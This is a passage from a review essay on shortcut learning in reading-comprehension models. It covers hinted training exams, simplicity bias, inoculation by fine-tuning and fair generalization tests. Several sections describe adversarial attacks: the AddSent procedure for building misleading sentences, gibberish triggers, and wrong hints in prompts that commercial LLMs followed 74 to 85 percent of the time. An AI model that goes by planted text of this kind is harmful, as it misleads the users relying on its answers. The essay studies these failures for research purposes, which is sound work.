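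Shinoda and colleagues also added training questions on which a shortcut fails. On SQuAD, BERT scored equally well on questions where the first-sentence shortcut works and questions where it fails when the shortcut failed on 70% of training questions. The two RACE shortcuts required 80% and 90%. They conclude that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the fewer counterexamples training requires. This seems to contradict a 2021 study of grammatical tasks by Lovering and colleagues, in which clues that were easier to extract required more counterexamples. The results may differ because Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on both kinds of question. Questions that word matching can answer may be easier for any reader, so a gap could remain even after the model stopped using the shortcut.

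RoBERTa did better than BERT on SQuAD questions where none of the shortcuts worked, although the two have the same architecture and trained on the same questions. Their pretraining differed, so they started with different parameters. What a network learns from an easy training set therefore depends partly on what it could already do. The neural readers started with only word vectors.

### When a harder rule is worth learning

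Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. In their idealised account, a learner chooses the rule with the lowest total cost, which is the number of bits it takes to state the rule plus the bits lost to imperfect predictions. For the hinted exam, let $C$ be the cost of stating a rule and $D$ the bits it loses per question. Reading becomes the cheaper rule when the number of training questions $N$ satisfies

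$$N\,(D_{\text{copy}} - D_{\text{read}}) \;>\; C_{\text{read}} - C_{\text{copy}}$$

Reading is the more complicated rule, so the right-hand side is positive. On the hinted exam, copying loses almost nothing, so the left-hand side is zero or negative however large $N$ is. Adding more hinted questions therefore would not make reading worthwhile.

If one question in ten has no hint and a learner that copies must guess on those, copying loses 2 bits on each of them, or an average of 0.2 bits per question. If reading loses nothing and takes 20,000 more bits to state (an invented figure), it gives the shorter total description above 100,000 questions. With no hints at all, that threshold is 10,000. Both thresholds correspond to 10,000 questions without hints, so on this account only the number of those questions matters. The control missing from the experiment by Lai and colleagues would therefore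 be worth running.

Marty and colleagues tested their account on coloured digits and found that networks switched from one clue to another roughly as predicted. They also describe a case in which more data makes things worse, because the learner can then use complicated clues that predict the training data well but fail elsewhere.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a network may rely on an easy clue even when a harder one is more accurate. Their network received 32-digit strings of zeros and ones. A weighted sum of the digits could extract the easy clue but not the hard one. The network relied more on the easy clue even when it was right only 80% of the time and the hard clue was right 90% of the time. It trained on only 256 examples, which may have been too few to justify the harder rule.

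In image experiments where colour and shape each identified the class perfectly, the networks mostly learned colour, which was already easier to extract before training. In some layers of one network, shape became harder to extract than before training. If something similar happens with text, a reading-comprehension model trained on hints might lose information useful for reading, but nobody has tested these models for this.

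*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that a network's preference for simple rules also depends on design choices, particularly the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input.

### Training data that fit two rules

The hinted exam is ambiguous because copying the hint and reading both give the right answer on every training question. Linguists and computer scientists have studied smaller versions of this problem, where it is easier to tell which rule a model has learned.

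In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) created 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes. In one task, every training sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences in the other class have neither. Each test sentence has only one of these features, so the model's classifications show whether it learned the linguistic rule about the verb or the surface rule about "the".

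The researchers pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and also used the published model, which had seen about 30 billion. They first checked that each model could learn each feature when the training data made clear which one mattered. Most could, but some models with little pretraining failed on two of the grammatical features. The researchers then trained the models on the ambiguous tasks, adding a few sentences that only the linguistic rule classifies correctly.

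| Words of pretraining | Share of clarifying sentences at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not fully reached at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3 and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1 and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | partly won with none |

A model pretrained on 100 million words could generally recognise the linguistic feature but still used the surface rule when both worked. Even the published RoBERTa often used the surface rule when nothing in the training data contradicted it. So the readers trained on hints may have been able to learn to read, even though this training didn't lead them to. However, these tests covered single grammatical features in artificial sentences, and answering a RACE question takes much more than that.

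Chance also affects which rule a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models that learned to turn statements into questions from ambiguous examples. For "The dog that can swim has eaten", the correct rule moves "has" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A rule based only on word order might move "can". The researchers trained models that differed only in their random starting numbers, and with some training mixtures, one group of models got nearly everything right and the other got nearly everything wrong. Parikh and colleagues couldn't have seen such a split from single runs, but it is less likely on the hinted exam, where copying is much easier than reading.

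### Shortcuts in fine-tuned language models

The models in recent studies can already read before fine-tuning, but it can still teach them a shortcut. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) added a marker to the start of every negative film review and none of the positive ones, then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to tell the two apart. On test reviews where the marker no longer indicated the answer, the model was about 51% accurate, and guessing would get 50%. Before fine-tuning, it had scored about 87%.

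This is perhaps the nearest modern equivalent of the hinted-training experiment, and the result is much the same. The reviews contained a signal, since the original model could classify them, although Sun and Troitskii describe the marker as the only signal available to fine-tuning. With the marker present, the model didn't need the reviews. When the researchers shrank the changes that fine-tuning had made to the parameters, accuracy rose back towards 87%. That is unsurprising, because removing the changes altogether restores the original model. But it shows that a model can score near chance while retaining an ability it had shortly before, whereas the neural readers had no earlier reading ability to recover.

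Sun and Troitskii kept only the largest components of the changes on four other datasets with naturally occurring shortcuts. This narrowed the gap between questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails by 23 to 68%. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so those models had learned something useful along with the shortcut.

A related problem occurs when one language model learns from reasoning that another wrote. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on reasoning written with the answer in view with models trained on reasoning written without it. The first group stated the right answer within the first fifth of their reasoning in 45 to 49% of cases, compared with about 36% for the second group. The first group also wrote more and scored worse when they had to find an answer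 themselves.

Shortcuts don't always replace other skills. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) is about models that answer questions about videos. On one test, fine-tuning raised accuracy without the video by 17 points but left accuracy with the video unchanged, so the model relied less on the video. On another test, the video improved the model's accuracy more than it had before fine-tuning, even though the model had also learned a shortcut. Neither more training data nor a different underlying model prevented the shortcut.

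*Think Twice* (2023) reports that larger models with more pretraining generally rely less on shortcuts in SQuAD, with some exceptions. It also warns that a better score on a different dataset doesn't prove a model has stopped using shortcuts, because some of the same ones may work there too.

The ease of learning a rule therefore only partly explains whether a network learns it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on the finding by Lovering and colleagues that two things predict how much a clue influences a model: how easily the model can extract it after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. This finding fits most of the results above, including the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, but it is less useful for predicting what a model will learn from a new dataset whose clues nobody has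 yet listed.

Several recent methods try to find or counteract shortcuts without such a list. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, note that shortcut examples are hard to identify by their loss because they reduce it so efficiently. They instead look for examples whose gradients concentrate on the answer and do little to improve performance on separate validation questions. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), repeating difficult examples more often made learning more even and lowered the loss on new text. However, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that when models that answer questions about images were fine-tuned on more examples where shortcuts fail, they improved on those examples but got worse on ordinary ones.

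*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes telling a model during training to use the shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance had higher ratings. In some runs, the training prompts included an instruction to rate such reviews higher. At test time, the instruction was removed and the pattern was reversed. The model trained with the instruction did much better than the one trained without it, plausibly because the instruction already accounted for the pattern, so training did less to build it into the model's general way of rating reviews.

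The hinted exam happens to include something similar, since each passage opens with a notice that the answer is at the end. A language model that can follow instructions might learn to copy the last sentence only when the notice is present, and still be able to read other passages. The neural readers had never learned to follow instructions, so they processed the notice as just more text at the start of the passage.

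## Telling a weak model from uninformative training data

A model can fail a test because it is unable to learn the skill or because its training data never required it. This ambiguity is the main objection to Parikh and colleagues' conclusion. Their five neural readers trained on passages that ended with the answer, so copying the ending was always enough to answer correctly. After such training, a network that can't learn to read would score about 28% on the original exam, but so might a network that could have learned.

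Researchers had faced the same ambiguity two years earlier, when they made reading-comprehension questions harder by adding misleading sentences. Their follow-up experiments went much further than any done with the hinted exam. They show how to separate the two explanations and how easily an attempt to do so can go wrong.

### Sentences that resemble the question

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models on SQuAD passages with a *distracting sentence* added at the end, which resembles the question but doesn't change the right answer. Their main procedure, AddSent, creates this sentence in four steps. For one passage about Nikola Tesla, the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is Prague.

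1. AddSent changes the meaning of the question. It swaps nouns and adjectives for their antonyms, and names and numbers for others with similar GloVe vectors. "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881".
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list covering 26 types. For Prague, the fake answer is Chicago.
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
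4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and other crowd workers reject sentences that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the right answer.

The last step leaves up to five sentences per question. AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder version, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

With AddSent, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4%. BiDAF fell from 75.5 to 34.3%, and Mnemonic Reader, which held up best, fell from 78.5 to 46.6%. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5%, but this overstates how much the sentences misled them, because AddSent keeps the worst of several results and so counts an ordinary slip on any one of them. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison. With it, people scored 89.2%, a drop of 3.4 points, while the sixteen models averaged 46.6%, a drop of almost 29 points.

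Jia and Liang looked more closely at BiDAF and one other design and found that when the distracting sentence changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. The models stayed correct more often when the passage repeated a run of words from the question exactly. Both results suggest that the models look for the part of the passage that best matches the question. Even ten-word strings of gibberish, which a search procedure assembled from common words and words in the question, lowered the models' average F1 to 6.7%.

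Jia and Liang thought it unlikely that such models truly understand language, much as Parikh and colleagues did later. But their sixteen models included a simple statistical model with no neural network, and its score also halved, from 50.4% to 23.2%. All sixteen were trained on SQuAD. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), Wang and Bansal point out that most answers in SQuAD are in sentences worded much like the question, so training rarely penalises a model for choosing the sentence that best matches the question. A model trained on SQuAD therefore has little opportunity to learn that a statement about Tadakatsu in 1881 doesn't answer a question about Tesla in 1880.

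### Training on distracting sentences

The obvious check is to train a model on adversarial examples. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the training questions and retrained BiDAF on the results together with the ordinary training set. Its F1 score on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, while its score on ordinary SQuAD fell by less than a point. Without their further tests, this result would suggest that BiDAF could tell a relevant sentence from a merely similar one and had only lacked examples.

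They then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the passage and changed the fake answers, so that a question about a person got "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained BiDAF scored 39.2%, compared with 34.3% without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

The neural readers trained on the hinted exam learned to look for the answer in the closing sentence, while BiDAF learned to rule that sentence out. They learned these rules because a sentence's position was enough to answer the training questions without comparing what the sentences mean. BiDAF did better because its training set still included ordinary questions.

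This second failure doesn't prove that BiDAF is incapable either. Every distracting sentence in its new training set was at the end of the passage, so the objection to the first test applies to this one too. Wang and Bansal therefore varied the training data. They put the sentence at a random place in the passage and drew each fake answer at random from all SQuAD answers of the right type. Their model was a stronger relative of BiDAF, with an extra attention layer and word vectors from a pretrained language model. A fifth of its training examples had distracting sentences. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

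| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distracting sentence at the end | Distracting sentence at the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent sentences, always at the end | 83.8 | 79.6 | 46.9 |
| With varied sentences | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

The second row reproduces the result of Jia and Liang. In the third row, the model does equally well wherever the sentence is and recovers about four fifths of the performance it lost to the moved sentence. Much of the original failure was therefore due to the training data. The result isn't proof for BiDAF itself, since the pretrained word vectors may have helped.

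Randomizing the position of the sentence containing the fake answer mattered more than varying the fake answers. A model trained with random positions but the old fixed list of fake answers still scored 73.7% when tested with different fake answers. A model trained with the sentence always at the start scored 79.8% on tests with it at the start and 60.2% on tests with it at the end.

Wang and Bansal also suspected a weakness in the model. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors, so changing "domestic" to "foreign" may have little effect on a network. They added two markers to each word, one showing whether the other text contains an antonym of it and one showing whether it contains a synonym. They argue that the markers make the model more robust only if it also trains on distracting sentences. Their figures don't really support this, since the markers added about two points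 with AddSent whether or not the model trained on such sentences. Such a small gain suggests that missing knowledge of antonyms explains little of the original 42-point drop.

### When the remedy teaches a new shortcut

All of Wang and Bansal's test sentences came from variants of AddSent. Their model might therefore have learned to recognise such sentences wherever they appear, rather than to judge whether a sentence answers the question.

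Si, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, found a similar effect on RACE. They altered a question, joined it to a wrong option and inserted the result at a random place in the passage, then did the same with a second wrong option. These insertions lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 83.7% to 62.3%. Annotators still answered 89.8% of a sample of 50 such questions correctly, so the passages remained readable.

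After the researchers added altered copies of a quarter of the training questions to the training set, RoBERTa scored 88.0% with the distracting sentences and 82.1% on the ordinary exam. It must have been getting some help from the distracting sentences, since it scored higher with them than without them.

To find out how, they inserted the question together with its *correct* answer, which is almost the same edit as Parikh and colleagues' P2. RoBERTa scored 95.8% on these passages after ordinary training, but only 19.7%, which is below chance, after training on distracting sentences. It had learned that an option next to a near-copy of the question is wrong. Placing the sentences randomly couldn't prevent this, because the rule held wherever the sentence appeared.

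This RoBERTa avoids the option that the added sentence names, whereas a reader trained on the hinted exam picks it. Neither training set contained both true and false additions, so neither required checking an added sentence against the rest of the passage.

*Zuse* (2026), a report on a family of models that make classification decisions in 27 European languages, describes the same mistake. The training data contained planted notes that always named a wrong option, and one model was more accurate on documents with such notes (81.7%) than on clean documents (75.6%). In a later run, some of the training notes named the right option, and accuracy was 71.9% with notes and 75.5% without. These were single runs that also differed in another setting, but the second result is more believable because misleading notes ought to do some harm.

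### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned the idea of retraining into a general procedure for finding out why a model fails. They call it *inoculation*. (It has nothing to do with the inoculation prompts described earlier, which tell a model to use a shortcut during training.)

The procedure starts with a model that does well on its original test and badly on a harder one, the challenge test. The researchers fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples, from five up to 1,000, and then score it on both tests again. If $A$ is a score on the challenge test and $O$ a score on the original test, the result can be expressed as

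$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{O_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| Result of fine-tuning | Interpretation | Challenges with this result |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and the original score holds | The original training data lacked variety | Shared words, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a weakness that exposure doesn't cure | Spelling errors, unequal length |
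| The original score falls | The two sets of data conflict in some way | Numbers, distracting sentences |

Five of the six challenges use pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One challenge adds "and true is true" to the second sentence, and another adds "and false is not true". Neither addition changes the right answer, but both mislead models that rely on shared words or on "not" as a sign of contradiction. One network closed over 90% of the gap on both after 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the number in its original training set. The 100 examples probably did not give it a new ability, so its initial failure is weak evidence about what such a network can learn.

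With misspelled words, by contrast, fine-tuning hardly helped, even for a version of the network that also processed words letter by letter. The result for sentences of unequal length is less informative, because that network had lost only 2.5% on these before fine-tuning.

On the challenge with numbers, the same network closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its score on the original test fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubt that it had learned arithmetic, because three crude rules correctly answer 82% of the challenge questions. One rule is to choose "neither" whenever the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than". The network probably learned rules like these.

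"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" tested distracting sentences with AddOneSent examples, which are the same for every model. After fine-tuning on 400 of these examples, BiDAF closed about 60% of the gap between its performance on them and on ordinary SQuAD, but lost about 7% on ordinary SQuAD. A second model showed the same trend. The paper suggests that BiDAF again took advantage of the distracting sentence always being last.

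Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, checked this with ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model. They fine-tuned it on passages that ended with the distracting sentence, then tested it on passages in that order and on passages with their sentences shuffled. After training on 700 randomly chosen questions, the model had closed 67% of the gap on the unshuffled passages but only 28% on the shuffled ones. So more than half of the improvement depended on sentence position.

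The choice of questions also made a difference. Chen and Tanrikulu fine-tuned the model on the 500 questions where the quality of its answers had varied most from one pass through the data to the next. This closed 81% of the gap on passages in their usual order and 40% on shuffled passages. They interpret the gains on shuffled passages as a sign that the benefit doesn't depend on position, but this seems too strong, because the difference between the two tests grew from 2 points before fine-tuning to more than 7 afterwards with either choice of questions. They also appear to have taken the fine-tuning questions from the same 1,787 that they used for testing, which would inflate all the scores after fine-tuning.

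So the outcomes of inoculation are harder to interpret than the table suggests. A model may close the gap by learning a new shortcut, and a model that doesn't improve may have needed more examples. The procedure works best when the final test rules out the likely shortcuts. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) does this for negation. It examines models that have learned how pairs of words are related but not that "not" reverses the inference. For instance, someone who has a dog has an animal, but someone who doesn't have a dog may still have an animal. The researchers fine-tuned the models on a limited set of negated sentences, chosen so that a model could pass the test only by learning the reversal as a general rule rather than for particular words.

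A similar test would help explain why the neural readers did worse on the Q2 version of the exam, which told them which options were wrong. Ordinary RACE questions don't end with "Answer is not ...", and nobody has checked whether a few hundred examples would have taught the readers what the phrase means. Researchers still propose inoculation for new kinds of failure. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), for example, suggests inoculating models against short strings of words that make them fail on many different inputs, to find out whether the model, the data or both are at fault.

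### Inoculating a reader trained on hints

Nobody seems to have inoculated a reader trained on the hinted exam, although the experiment would take little compute. The original exam would serve as the challenge test, on which the Stanford reader scores 27.0% after training on hints. One would fine-tune copies of this reader on growing samples of ordinary RACE questions, perhaps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally all 87,866, and test each copy on both exams. The target on the original exam is 43.3%, the same network's score after ordinary training.

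The samples must be much larger than the 1,000 examples that Liu and colleagues used, because RACE is so hard for these networks that a few hundred questions may teach them almost nothing. But with large samples, the model may simply be learning RACE from scratch, so the experiment needs a control, a new network of the same design trained only on the same sample of ordinary questions.

| Result | What it would mean |
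|---|---|
| The reader trained on hints needs far fewer ordinary questions than the fresh network to reach 43% | Training on hints had taught it something useful that it wasn't using |
| Both networks improve at about the same rate | Training on hints taught it nothing useful for the original exam, but left it able to learn |
| The reader trained on hints improves more slowly, or stops well below 43% | Training on hints made it harder to teach |

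An equal rate of improvement seems most likely, and would point to the training data as the problem. A head start would most undermine Parikh and colleagues' conclusion that the models had learned only a pattern. It would still need checking, because copying hints also trains a network to match options to text, which might help a little on the original exam even if the network reads no better. Slow progress would indicate a weakness in the network or in how it trains. Its attention might, for instance, be so fixed on the end of the passage that small adjustments can't move it. The experiment would therefore need to try several learning rates (the size of each adjustment), as Liu and colleagues did for every sample.

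The score on the hinted exam matters less. It may fall during fine-tuning because copying no longer works on the ordinary questions. Including some hinted questions in each sample would show whether one network can answer both kinds.

Differences of less than 2 points would be hard to interpret, even before allowing for variation between training runs. On 4,934 questions, a score of 43% has a standard error of 0.7 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1 point.

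Even a score of 43% might not come from reading, since BERT scored about the same after training on the answer options alone. The experiment should therefore also test each copy on the exam with passages from other questions. If a copy still scored 43%, it would have learned only which options tend to be right, and the experiment would provide no evidence about reading.

### A formal condition for a fair test

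Researchers use inoculation to find the cause of a failure after it has happened. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) ask beforehand whether the training data contain enough information for any model to pass the test. If they don't, failing it isn't evidence that the model is weak.

Their definition applies to tasks that can be solved in steps, each combining the results of earlier ones. They imagine a simple baseline learner that knows the order of the steps and memorises the result of each step it sees. A training set is *fair* if this learner can master the whole task from it. The learner can do this if the set includes every step applied to every input that step could receive.

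They illustrate this with eight sentences of logic. Each has the form "if A, then B", written $A \Rightarrow B$, which is false only when $A$ is true and $B$ is false. $T$ stands for true and $F$ for false. The symbol $\neg$ reverses the truth value after it, and $\varepsilon$ leaves it unchanged.

| Training sentence | Value | Test sentence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T \Rightarrow \varepsilon F$ | false | $T \Rightarrow \neg T$ | false |
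| $T \Rightarrow \neg F$ | true | $T \Rightarrow \varepsilon T$ | true |
| $F \Rightarrow \neg T$ | true | $F \Rightarrow \neg F$ | true |
| $F \Rightarrow \varepsilon T$ | true | $F \Rightarrow \varepsilon F$ | true |

The training set must show $\neg$ and $\varepsilon$ each applied to both $T$ and $F$, and $\Rightarrow$ with all four combinations of true and false. The four training sentences do this. For example, the learner can work out the unseen test sentence $T \Rightarrow \neg T$ because the third training sentence shows that $\neg T$ is false, and the first shows that "if true, then false" is false. Without the third sentence, the training set would not show $\neg$ applied to $T$. The learner might guess that the result is false, but nothing in the data would rule out its being true.

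During training, the learner must also receive the result of every step, not only the value of the whole sentence. Geiger and colleagues gave their neural networks the same help on a larger task with artificial English sentences such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". Four standard networks still got only 47 to 54% of new sentence pairs right, where guessing gets 33%. One of the four, a recurrent network, had got 98% of its training pairs right. Two networks designed to combine the sentences step by step got 80% and 90% of new pairs right.

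Since the training set was fair, Geiger and colleagues blame the design of the standard networks. Most of these networks reduce each of the two sentences to a single vector before comparing them, and larger networks did no better. This result gives some support to Parikh and colleagues, because the neural readers also reduce the passage to a single vector before comparing it with the options. But logic puzzles with nested quantifiers are a much stricter test than a school exam, and a network could fail them and still read ordinary stories reasonably well.

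### Is the condition necessary?

A task that meets the condition is possible to learn. It is less clear whether a task that doesn't meet it is unfair. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) points out that Geiger and colleagues are inconsistent about this. Their formal definition describes a sufficient property, but in the surrounding text they call it a "minimal requirement", which would make it necessary.

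Moisio and colleagues accept that this condition is sufficient but think it is far too strict to be necessary. People understand sentences with structures they have never come across, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of a model meant to generalise as people do. Moisio and colleagues also report the opposing view of Jabbar and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that such a task isn't well posed unless the training data include the relevant structure in the relevant position.

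In the disputed task, a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as the object of a sentence ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"). The test uses such phrases as the subject ("The pizza in the oven burned"). This is unfair under Geiger and colleagues' condition, because the training data contain no examples of how a subject of this form combines with a verb.

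A small Transformer, the type of network underlying BERT and current language models, got about 2% of the test sentences right. Moisio and colleagues then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, in both subject and object position. These included phrases with adjectives, relative clauses and plurals, but never the kind of subject used in the test. Accuracy rose to 69%, and then to 92% with more verb tenses and two invented kinds of phrase. Adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds had made no difference.

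The Transformer therefore learned to do something that its training data never showed directly, which is good evidence that the condition isn't necessary. Again, a failure that looked like a limit of the network depended mostly on the data. But the successful training sets did favour the right rule, without proving it, because they contained many examples suggesting that whatever can be an object can also be a subject.

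### Was the hinted-training experiment fair?

The strict condition isn't useful for the hinted exam, because reading a story isn't a fixed series of steps with known results. RACE doesn't label "he" as referring to Sir Rowland Hill, for example, so even the ordinary exam would be unfair by that standard. But the idea behind the condition still applies. If two rules fit all the training data equally well but only one works on the test, a learner needs some other reason to choose the right one.

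On the hinted exam, copying and reading both fit every training question. But the neural readers were far from perfect at reading, so the data favoured copying, which gets many more hinted questions right than the skill they acquire from ordinary training. Their failure on an exam with nothing to copy is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that they couldn't have learned more from other data.

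On the other hand, the hinted training set still contained everything in the ordinary one, since the only change was the two added sentences. In the experiment with distracting sentences, by contrast, models trained on SQuAD had seen hardly any examples of what they needed to learn. One could also argue that real training data always contain some easy clues, so a learner that stops at the easiest one will cause trouble outside the laboratory too.

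Both sides are right about the data but disagree about what one may expect of the learner. The definition of Geiger and colleagues helps explain the disagreement because it always refers to a particular baseline learner. The hinted training set is as good as the ordinary one for a baseline that ignores the first and last sentence of every passage, but it teaches only copying to a baseline that uses the whole passage and adopts the easiest rule that works. Nothing in the hinted exam indicates that the first baseline is the right one. A person might guess that from knowing what exams are for, but the networks had no such knowledge.

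The experiment is therefore a fair test of what these networks tend to learn, and all five designs learned to copy and almost nothing else that was useful on the original exam. But Parikh and colleagues drew a conclusion about what the networks are capable of learning, which the experiment doesn't fairly test.

The experiment would be a much better test if the closing sentence named one of the four options at random, so that it was right in a quarter of the training passages. If it were right half the time, following it would still beat the 43% that these models get from ordinary training. At 25%, it would carry no information about the answer, and only the story, the question and the wording of the options could help. If the models still scored 28% on the original exam, it would be hard to attribute that score to the training data.

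## Repeating the test on pretrained and present-day models

The neural readers did poorly on the ordinary exam, made little use of answers written into the passage, and learned little from training with hints except how to copy them. Pretrained models do much better on the exam, and they follow hints so readily that a wrong hint often misleads them. It is less clear what they would learn from a training set that supplies the answers, because much of the research is about training on easier questions that still take some skill.

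### Scores on the ordinary exam

RACE scores rose quickly once researchers began to use pretrained models:

| Who answered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Five neural readers | 41.8–44.1 |
| BERT, larger version | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa | 82.9 |
| Crowd workers | 73.3 |
| Chinese university students, on 800 high-school questions | 77.9 |

BERT and RoBERTa learned the exam from the same training questions as the neural readers. They also had pretraining on general text and much larger networks of a newer design, and together these nearly doubled the score. The poor results of the neural readers therefore don't reveal a limit on neural networks in general. Nor were RACE's training questions useless, at least for a network that had already learned from other text. (Some of the improvement isn't reading, since BERT got 44% after training on the answer options alone.)

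RoBERTa's score is already so high that RACE can't measure much further progress. If 18% of the questions lack a unique right answer, a perfect reader who agreed with the answer key on half of those would score 91%. A model that scored well above that would probably have learned the question writers' habits or been trained on the answer key.

Later models also score near the maximum on other school tests. For *SARA*, a test of pupils' reading skills, *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension* (2025) reports averages of 87.6% for students, 98.8% for GPT-4o and 99.1% for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. These figures aren't comparable with RACE scores because they average over subtests such as word recognition, vocabulary and sentence processing, and most of the subtests don't involve a long passage.

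### Turning a model's probabilities into an answer

A neural reader has one output for each option, so its choice is unambiguous. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and researchers have to decide how to turn these into a choice. One method scores the text of each option:

$$s_k = \sum_t \log \pi\left(w_{k,t} \mid x,\, w_{k,1}, \dots, w_{k,t-1}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the passage and question, $w_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th word of option $k$, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to that word. The other method lists all four options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D.

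The methods can disagree. On the stamp question, "Tom" is one short, common name, while "Sir Rowland Hill" has three words, each of which lowers the total. A model could therefore prefer Tom for reasons unrelated to the story. Researchers often divide the total by the option's length to reduce this effect. The letter method avoids the problem but requires the model to connect each letter with its option.

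*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several known faults of both methods. Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2021 that generic phrases can take probability away from the intended answer. Robinson and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 could give "A" the highest probability regardless of the order of the options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2025) found that how the space before an answer letter is handled can change accuracy by up to 11%.

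Guo, Zhang and colleagues add a more extreme case, using RACE's high-school questions. A model received an exam question with a short note about the passage and had to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer correctly from the note alone, choosing 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The scoring program used only the probabilities of those five numbers as the next word. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer with a letter, and the model usually followed that instruction first. In 118 of 120 prompts, a letter was the most probable next word for Qwen3-4B, and the five numbers typically had a combined probability of about $10^{-15}$.

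The program rescaled these tiny probabilities and produced a forecast anyway. The researchers scored the forecasts by how often a question answered correctly got a higher forecast than one answered incorrectly, so guessing would score 0.5. Three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62. Anyone who had seen only the 0.49 would have concluded that the models couldn't make such forecasts.

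Scoring details mattered much less for plain letter answers. The same three models answered 240 RACE questions from their own notes, and adding a space before the letter in the scored text left each model's choice unchanged 96 to 98% of the time. This is some reassurance about letter-based scores, but the comparison didn't include scores based on the text of the options.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

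RACE's questions came from public websites, and the collection has been online since 2017. Web text used for pretraining may therefore include the questions and their answers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, could not rule this out for the four collections they used, and they call detecting such overlap an unsolved problem. Qwen-72B, one of the models they used, seems to have been trained on questions from one of the collections, with the reasoning written out.

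The evidence is better for RoBERTa. It scored 85.6% on OneStopQA, which Berzak and colleagues wrote after RoBERTa's release, so memorised questions can't explain the score. For more recent models, a high RACE score alone doesn't show whether the model is reading or relying on memory.

In the tests below, overlap can make a model look less sensitive to a change in the passage, because the model may give a memorised answer regardless of the new text. Overlap should also make a model harder to mislead with a wrong hint, so memorisation is unlikely to explain results in which models follow wrong hints.

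### Right and wrong hints in the prompt

When Parikh and colleagues added hints to the exam passages, no neural reader gained more than 1.8 points. Current language models respond very differently. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a sentence such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The results, in percent, were:

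| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a right hint | Chose the option named by a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 100 | 74 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 100 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 99 | 85 |

The three models got 33 answers wrong in total without hints and one wrong with correct hints, so this part of the 2019 finding doesn't hold for these models. They do better when given the answer, as Parikh and colleagues expected of a machine that can read, although copying a letter from a hint takes no understanding.

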